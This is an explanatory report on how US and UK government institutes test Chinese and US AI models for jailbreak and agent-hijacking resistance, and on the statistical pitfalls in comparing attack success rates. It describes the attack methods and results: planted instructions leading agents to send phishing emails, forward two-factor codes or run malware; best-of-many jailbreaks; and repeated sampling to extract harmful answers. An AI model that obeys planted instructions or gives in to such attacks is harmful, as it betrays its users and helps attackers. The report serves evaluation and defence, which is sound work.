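# Methodological pitfalls in government comparisons of AI model safety across companies

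## Jailbreaks, agent hijacking and the bodies that test for them

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and often add other safeguards around the models. Government institutes test how well these protections withstand attempts to bypass them. Some tests compare models from several companies, and officials and legislators cite the results when they warn against a product, restrict it or clear it for release. The main US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both study jailbreak attacks, which mostly concern chat models, and hijacking attacks, which concern agents.

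### Attacks on chat models and on agents

A chat model takes in text and returns text, and nothing further happens unless a person acts on its answer. An agent is the same kind of model inside a *scaffold*, which is software that gives the model tools and memory. The scaffold sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, such as a mail program or a file browser. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is complete. Unless the operator requires a person to approve each step, an agent can send an email or delete a file on its own.

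A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. Suppose a publisher's chatbot about a detective novel refuses to name the murderer. A user then asks for a short play in which a librarian reads the last page aloud, and the chatbot writes a play that names the murderer. Safety testers use more dangerous requests and more elaborate attacks, but the user is still the attacker and still gets the blocked answer by changing the input. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. It is more serious because an attacker who has one does not need a new method for each request.

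In *agent hijacking*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in data that the agent will read in order to divert it from the user's task. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, which includes a message from a stranger telling any assistant that reads it to put "buy biscuits" in the user's calendar, and the agent does so. A post by the US institute's staff on CAISI's *Technical Blog* attributes the weakness to the way developers build agents, in which the model receives trusted instructions and outside material such as emails, files and web pages as one combined input, with no clear boundary between them for attackers to overcome.

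Each scenario in a hijacking test pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious one. For its early experiments, CAISI used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Some of the malicious tasks were trivial, such as sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. The worst required the agent to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

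Testers usually summarize such tests by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or hijacking scenarios in which the attack succeeded. If testers put 30 harmful requests to a model under a jailbreak and it answers 24 of them, the rate is 24/30, or 80%. Some testers instead report the share of attacks that failed, here 20%, and call it resistance. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, has to decide whether each attack succeeded. This is often not obvious, because a model can answer half of a question or answer it wrongly.

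A plain average also gives every item the same weight, so the innocuous email counts as much as the ransom scheme. CAISI therefore recommended looking at the rate for each malicious task as well as the overall figure.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

*Model-level safeguards* are refusals the developer trains into the model. *System-level safeguards* are protections that whoever serves the model places around it, such as classifiers that screen user inputs and model outputs. An operator can also shape behaviour through the *system prompt*, standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

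Chinese chatbots are a harmless example of the difference. The versions that companies host for users in China have keyword filters for political topics, in addition to whatever restraint the developer trained into the model. The downloadable versions of the same companies' models have only the trained restraint. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* tested four Chinese models, including DeepSeek, in both forms with questions about politics, law and history. It used Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for the less censored form.

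The same difference exists between closed and open-weight models generally. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters, the numbers that training produces, and offers access through an app or a programming interface, so requests pass through whatever screening the developer has installed. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it. The download includes the refusals the model was trained to make, but not the developer's classifiers. Whoever runs the model can train the refusals away, and may or may not install other classifiers.

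Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models, and even Baidu, which had favored closed models, has begun to release the weights of some flagship models. If a test compares a downloaded Chinese model with a US model running on its developer's servers, the US model may therefore have two layers of protection and the Chinese model only one.

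### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The headline of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick's stated reason for the change was that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he also indicated that the institute would not abandon safety concerns.

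Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, interpreted the name change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The name alone is weak evidence of such a shift, and the mandate is better evidence.

The institute's name changed a second time in the autumn of 2026, probably because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the signing as the start of "the Era of Super Intelligence". Within two weeks, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The institute's earlier comparisons of Chinese and US models carry the name CAISI.

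NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the institute's current mandate. The institute is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses US and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Its review of security vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence covers only adversaries' systems. The institute is also charged with guarding US technology against burdensome foreign regulation and working with NIST staff to secure US dominance of international standards. It therefore compares US products with foreign ones while promoting the US side. This doesn't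 show that any particular measurement is biased, but it is a reason to want the institute's methods made public.

CAISI's early access to closed models depends on voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

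The 2026 agreements allow testing before and after release. They also let developers hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers want these versions because refusals can hide what a model can do. Testing them helps measure the model's abilities but provides little evidence of how hard the released product is to jailbreak. CAISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, since anyone can download them.

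The institute also has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before deployment. The framework was not public at first. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised the document in August without releasing it. Control of the institute has also shifted. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. In November the Associated Press, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally,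 which raised concerns about the institute's independence.

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also started as an AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of the department, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better matched the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government announced a new criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, at the same time as the name change.

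According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment and shares its findings with the companies so that they can strengthen their safeguards. The factsheet describes the relationship as close collaboration but does not give the terms of access. Any institute that depends on developers' goodwill has some reason to be careful about how it ranks them in public.

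The two institutes also work together, so agreement between them is not always independent confirmation. For example, UK AISI red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) helped develop the new hijacking attacks that CAISI described in its blog.

### Why governments compare models

Governments compare models partly to guide procurement. NIST announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies acquire AI through a platform named USAi. Buyers have to choose among products, and a test of one model alone gives them little help. Rivalry between states is another motive. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the comparison in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. Britain's AI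 Security Institute lists policy decisions and work with developers among the uses of its test results.

Governments also have trouble relying on developers' own disclosures. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had such a result at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813, although China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) noted that the companies may have tested them privately.

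The count averages about 95 releases per company, so it very likely includes many minor variants, and the share for flagship models could be higher. It covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot show how they differ from US ones. It does show that anyone who wants to know how a given Chinese model behaves under attack will usually have to test it or find someone who has. Chinese institutions do some of this work too. CAICT, a government-backed research academy, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

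Jailbreak results from different testers can be hard to compare. NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, gave DeepSeek a score of 87% for jailbreak *resistance*, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. If that score is the share of attacks the model resisted, only about 13% got through. Holistic AI apparently tested a newer model, V3.2 Exp, and DeepSeek may have improved its refusals. But the two organisations also ran different tests, and milder attacks, or a grader less likely to call an answer harmful, could account for much of the gap. Likewise, when models from different companies are tested differently, a gap in their scores may reflect the tests rather than the models.

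## What the US government's comparisons tested and found

CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese AI models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with UK AISI. All five measured what the models can do. Only two also measured how easily an attacker can jailbreak or hijack them: the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models and the July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The US government's published evidence that Chinese models are less secure than US ones therefore comes mostly from two rounds of testing about nine months apart.

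### Three DeepSeek models, September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against leading US models. CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four *reference models*: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST described them as a mix of public benchmarks and private ones that CAISI had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, which leaves at most six for security and political censorship.

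In the hijacking tests, which took place in a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or passed on the user's login credentials. These tasks resemble the ones CAISI used in its January 2025 experiments with AgentDojo, described in its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, and the DeepSeek evaluation probably reused or extended them. In one of the January tasks, CAISI gave an agent command-line access to a simulated user's computer and planted an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. In another, the instruction was to send everyone the user had a meeting with a personalised email containing a link that an attacker could control. In a third, it was to forward a two-factor authentication code, the one-time code that confirms a login, to an untrusted recipient.

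NIST reported that in its hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. This ratio doesn't show the actual rates, which could be, for example, 60% and 5% or 12% and 1%.

Press accounts of the full report give a few rates for single tasks. Ticong (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out two-factor codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model produced none.

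These figures are second-hand and concern different models and tasks, but they suggest that the gap varied considerably by task. It was about ninefold for the two-factor codes, while no ratio can be calculated for phishing because the US rate was zero. Among the DeepSeek models, V3.1 did best on the performance benchmarks, but R1-0528 resisted attacks better.

In the jailbreak tests, the US reference models responded to 8% of the overtly malicious requests, compared with 94% for R1-0528. NIST called the jailbreaking technique common, but its summary omits the technique's name and the number of requests.

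Ticong gave ranges instead of averages. With public jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek produced detailed answers about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95 to 100% of tests, and US models did so in 5 to 12%. NIST's 8% for US models is within Ticong's range, but its 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 is just below it. The ranges may show results by subject, or they may use a different definition of an answer. Ticong also wrote that the tests used locally run weights, which cannot be true of closed models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4. NIST's averages are therefore safer to cite, though the gap between DeepSeek and the US models is very large in both sources.

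Most of the evaluation concerned other matters. The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions about China, 190 of them by Daily Security Review's count, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did. The underlying rates were low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for US models.

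### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next two evaluations contain no hijacking or jailbreak results. The first, published on 12 December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released five weeks earlier. CAISI compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three earlier DeepSeek models on eight benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, both models solved 40.0%, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The rest of the evaluation dealt with censorship and the model's downloads, which were low.

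On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered nine benchmarks in five domains and also compared costs. CAISI had committed to the set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the results. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks.

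To arrive at a figure like "eight months", CAISI needs a single scale for models that may not all have taken the same tests. It uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model then solves the task with probability

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

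CAISI has not published such a scale for security, but it included DeepSeek V4 among the models it compared with GLM-5.2 in security tests two months later.

### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July on its cover but cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI probably finished or revised it later. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It placed the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

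The security tests compared GLM-5.2 with four closed US models (GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8) and with open-weight Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The US models were tested with the safeguards in their public versions, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards included in the download. Z.ai had published no results of its own on agent security or safeguards.

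**Hijacking.** CAISI used HijackEval, its own private benchmark, in which agents work in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It ran two kinds of test. The first used *public attacks*, which are published attacks used unchanged. CAISI planted 31 of them in emails, calendar events and documents, with four malicious tasks for the agent to carry out, giving twelve combinations of task and hiding place.

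For each model and each combination, CAISI tried the attacks on a development set of scenarios and picked the one that worked best, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. It then measured that attack's success rate on a separate test set. The best of 31 attacks may owe part of its lead to luck, and measuring it again on fresh scenarios removes that advantage. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

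The second test used *adaptive attacks*, which testers develop or tune against the specific model being tested. CAISI's automated system searches for them by trying one candidate attack after another. After each candidate, it records the success rate of the best attack so far, which shows how quickly that rate rises during the search. CAISI did five independent runs and reported the median and the spread. This test was much narrower than the first, with one malicious task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of the search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

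The two tests measure different things. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, but a reader who saw just the first test could easily mistake it for a model that attackers cannot hijack.

**Malicious cyber requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, including planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Each was a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks are dual-use and a defender may need the same help as an attacker. CAISI sent each model the requests without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other models graded the answers. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak.

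A jailbroken model may respond without saying anything useful, so CAISI also counted how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer appeared in each response. The jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed.

**Agentic exploit development.** An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI took ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The full benchmark covers 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

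The same model refused most of the 30 cyber requests but none of the ten exploit tasks. CAISI attributed the difference to framing, because only the requests state a malicious purpose. If that is right, the model's refusals depend more on how a user describes the work than on the work itself, and an attacker who leaves out the purpose would not need a jailbreak.

**Biology questions.** CAISI also asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions, and did not publish how many there were. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but far more than the US models, and in more detail. This held with and without a public jailbreak, although here too jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The benchmark measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer scores as high as an equally detailed correct one.

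CAISI called the overall picture on GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed", and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. CAISI used only prompts to try to get past the model's refusals, but whoever runs the model can also train it to stop refusing.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

The fifth evaluation mainly tests hacking ability. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

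Kimi K3 scored 32% on the full ExploitBench. The top US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

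The assessment's only finding on safeguards is that they did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the tests. UK AISI and CAISI gave no refusal rate and did not test jailbreaks or hijacking. Readers also cannot use the assessment to compare refusals between models from different countries, because the closed US models had their system-level safeguards switched off.

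The table lists what the five evaluations published on security.

| Source and date | Models | Test and attacks | Number of items | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 and US frontier models | Hijacking in a simulated environment | Not in NIST's summary | Likelihood of following malicious instructions, as a ratio | R1-0528 12 times more likely on average |
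| NIST, Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 and US reference models | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Not in NIST's summary | Share of requests the model responded to | R1-0528 94%, US models 8% |
| CAISI, Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None | None | None | No security results |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | None | None | No security results |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, other Chinese models, closed US models | Hijacking, best of 31 public attacks | 4 malicious tasks in 3 hiding places | Attack success rate | No successful hijacking of GLM-5.2 |
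| CAISI, July 2026 | Same groups | Hijacking, adaptive attacks from an automated search | 1 malicious task in 1 hiding place, 5 runs | Success rate of the best attack so far | GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than US models |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Same groups | Malicious cyber requests, plain and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | 30 requests | Share of responses graded fully compliant; keywords present | GLM-5.2 refused most |
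| CAISI, July 2026 | Same groups | Agentic exploit development, no jailbreak | 10 tasks | Messages completed before a refusal or block, up to 300 | GLM-5.2 never refused |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Same groups | Sensitive biology questions, plain and with public jailbreaks | Not published | Share of responses graded fully compliant; keywords present | GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models, far more than US models |
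| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Exploit development and network attack, no jailbreak | 41 exploit tasks; 10 attempts on 1 network | No refusal rate given | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |

### How the method changed, and why the results do not form a trend

The 2026 tests follow advice CAISI gave in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* argued that testers should adapt their attacks to each new model, because a model that resists older attacks may have weaknesses of its own. The automated search in the GLM-5.2 assessment adapts attacks in this way.

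About a year after the January 2025 post, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others, and more capable models were not always more secure. CAISI helped design the analysis and was to receive the contestants' attack strategies, partly to improve its own measurements.

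The jailbreak tests also changed: the 2025 headline figure came from one common technique, while the 2026 tests used whichever public jailbreak worked best on each model. The 2025 figure was the share of requests a model "responded to". The main 2026 figure was the share of responses that graders scored as fully compliant, with detail measured separately. The exploit tasks tested whether a model will do dangerous work over many steps when nobody tells it that the purpose is bad, which a list of malicious requests does not test.

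These are mostly improvements, but they make the two rounds hard to compare. The difference between R1-0528's 94% in 2025 and GLM-5.2's refusals in 2026 does not show that Chinese developers largely solved the jailbreak problem within a year. The two models come from different companies, and CAISI gave no sign that they faced the same requests. Of the other changes, choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model should raise the measured rate, and counting only full compliance should lower it. Without the same models in both tests, nobody can work out the net effect. GLM-5.2 may well be harder to jailbreak than R1-0528 was, but the two reports do not show by how much.

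The hijacking results are also hard to compare. The 2025 headline result compares DeepSeek with US models of that year, while the 2026 one is an absolute result, that no public attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. The 2025 ratio of 12 would also change if US models became more or less secure, even if the security of DeepSeek's models stayed the same.

Between its censorship tests of DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI enlarged the set of questions and the list of narratives, and it stated that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, and Ticong had reported 12% for DeepSeek V3.1 a few months earlier. Because the test changed, these figures do not establish that Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was twice as high.

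A model's score on a benchmark of the same name can differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. Chance could explain some of the difference, as could a change in how the institutes ran the test. The difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best US models, but it would matter to anyone measuring a small improvement from one report to the next.

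CAISI can plot a trend in capabilities over time because it has results for 35 models on overlapping sets of tasks, which let it compare old models with new ones. The two rounds of security tests appear to have no model in common to connect them. CAISI could fairly easily make that connection for Chinese models, since the weights of R1-0528 are already public, by running R1-0528 through the 2026 tests and comparing its scores with those of GLM-5.2.

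## When two attack success rates can be compared

A model with an attack success rate of 94% is not necessarily less safe than one with a rate of 8%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a higher rate does support that conclusion. All six authors work at Microsoft, which has since signed a testing agreement with CAISI, but their argument is about method and takes its examples from academic studies of jailbreaks.

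### From a rate to a target quantity

Suppose a tester tries two jailbreaks on the same model, and one succeeds on 65% of harmful requests and the other on 40%. These figures accurately record the test, but concluding that the first jailbreak works better in general requires an inference about requests the tester never sent. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the old one survive for three years. Doctors use those figures to predict how future patients will do. They would reject a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

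The first premise of the argument is that a rate is an estimate. It estimates the *target quantity*, the true probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability has no definite value until the tester specifies three things. The success criteria *s* state which responses count as harmful. The distribution *D* states which harmful goals attackers have and how common each one is. The conditions *C* cover the attack itself, including the attacker's resources and access to the model. The target quantity is then

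α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1],

where P is a random request from D and R is the response an attacker obtains under C. An actual test has to make do with substitutes: a finite list of requests stands in for D, and a grader for s.

The second premise is that people who compare two rates to learn which model is safer are comparing two target quantities, and the rates are only evidence about them. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the comparison is sound if it makes sense to compare the two target quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own target quantity. A grader that misreads one model's answers more often than another's violates the second condition, because it can produce a gap between equally safe models.

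Giving every model the same test does not guarantee either condition. If a developer has trained a new model on a benchmark's questions, the new model's score no longer measures the same thing as an older model's. CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard benchmarks private, which makes developers less likely to train on them but also prevents outsiders from reading the requests and judging what D is. A valid comparison may also need different procedures, as when testers measure toxic speech in Canada in both English and French.

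A poor choice of requests can distort an attack success rate before anyone launches an attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested models with 160 requests that supposedly violated AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. Harmless questions may therefore account for much of the high compliance rate.

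This objection does not apply to CAISI's 30 cyber requests, since each one states a malicious or unauthorised purpose. However, this makes D narrow, because it includes only attackers who announce their intentions. The biology questions are harder to assess, because CAISI describes them only as sensitive, and a model that answers a sensitive question has not necessarily done anything wrong. For the same reason, GLM-5.2's results in the two subjects do not show that its biology safeguards are weaker than its cyber safeguards, since one set of requests may be more openly harmful than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another.

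### One response or the best of 392

An attack success rate usually measures the share of requests that succeed, not the share of individual tries. If a tester sends a request 50 times and gets one harmful answer, the request may count as a full success. The rule for combining tries is part of what the rate measures, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave it unclear.

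Their main example is a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, in two ways. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for the first and 89% for the second. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they ran a 500-step search and generated one response at the end. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the attack counted as a success if the grader judged that response harmful.

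If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1% and K = 392, this comes to 98%. A request that the model answers once in a hundred tries would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation, but a method that gets a single response would almost always fail on it. The two rates estimate different quantities, so we cannot use them to judge which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 tries too, using the intermediate strings it produced.

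They also ran Llama 2 again on the same 100 requests, with 49 responses per request at each setting of the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. About 20% of individual responses succeeded at almost every temperature, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance per response makes at least one success much more likely over 49 tries.

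In another experiment, they sent Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on that model, the best scored 88%, with about 50 variants per request, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the graders were different, but it suggests that repetition alone can succeed as often as many elaborate attacks.

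The counting rule can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone sends it any request. Model B always gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests and never does to the rest.

| Tries per request | Model A, at least one success | Model B, at least one success | Model A, every try succeeds | Model B, every try succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
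| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 10% | almost 0% | 10% |

With one try, model A looks twice as safe as model B. From the third try on, it looks less safe, and after 50 tries it has failed on about 92% of requests, compared with 10% for model B. The last two columns use a rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026) that measures how reliable an attack is by counting a request only if every try succeeds. Under that rule, model A looks safer as the number of tries increases.

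Real models do differ in this way. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a report that CAISI helped write in February 2026, describes two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical statements are valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each set. On the table problems, the models' answers to any one question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from one another. That is closer to model B's pattern, while the logic problems are closer to model A's. These are ordinary reasoning tasks, but an average attack success rate would not reveal the same difference between two models' safeguards.

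Putting a model's average rate into the formula is therefore a mistake. For model B, with an average of 10% and 50 tries, the formula gives 99.5%, but the right answer is 10%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why measured success rates tend to rise more slowly than the formula predicts. On any single task, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially as the tries increase, but a set of tasks usually includes some with tiny success probabilities, which slow the rise in the average. The same pattern appears in jailbreak tests that repeat each harmful request many times.

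The attempts may not be independent either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that near-duplicate attempts, random variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves, and recommends that testers publish both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. More attempts also give an error-prone grader more chances to record a false success.

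The right way to count successes depends on the attacker. A person at a chat window can send the same request many times, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success. For someone who can place only one hidden instruction in front of an agent, it is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With enough attackers, a rule that counts any success cannot rank models. NIST reported that contestants in the Gray Swan hijacking competition broke all 13 models, so the models tie by that rule.

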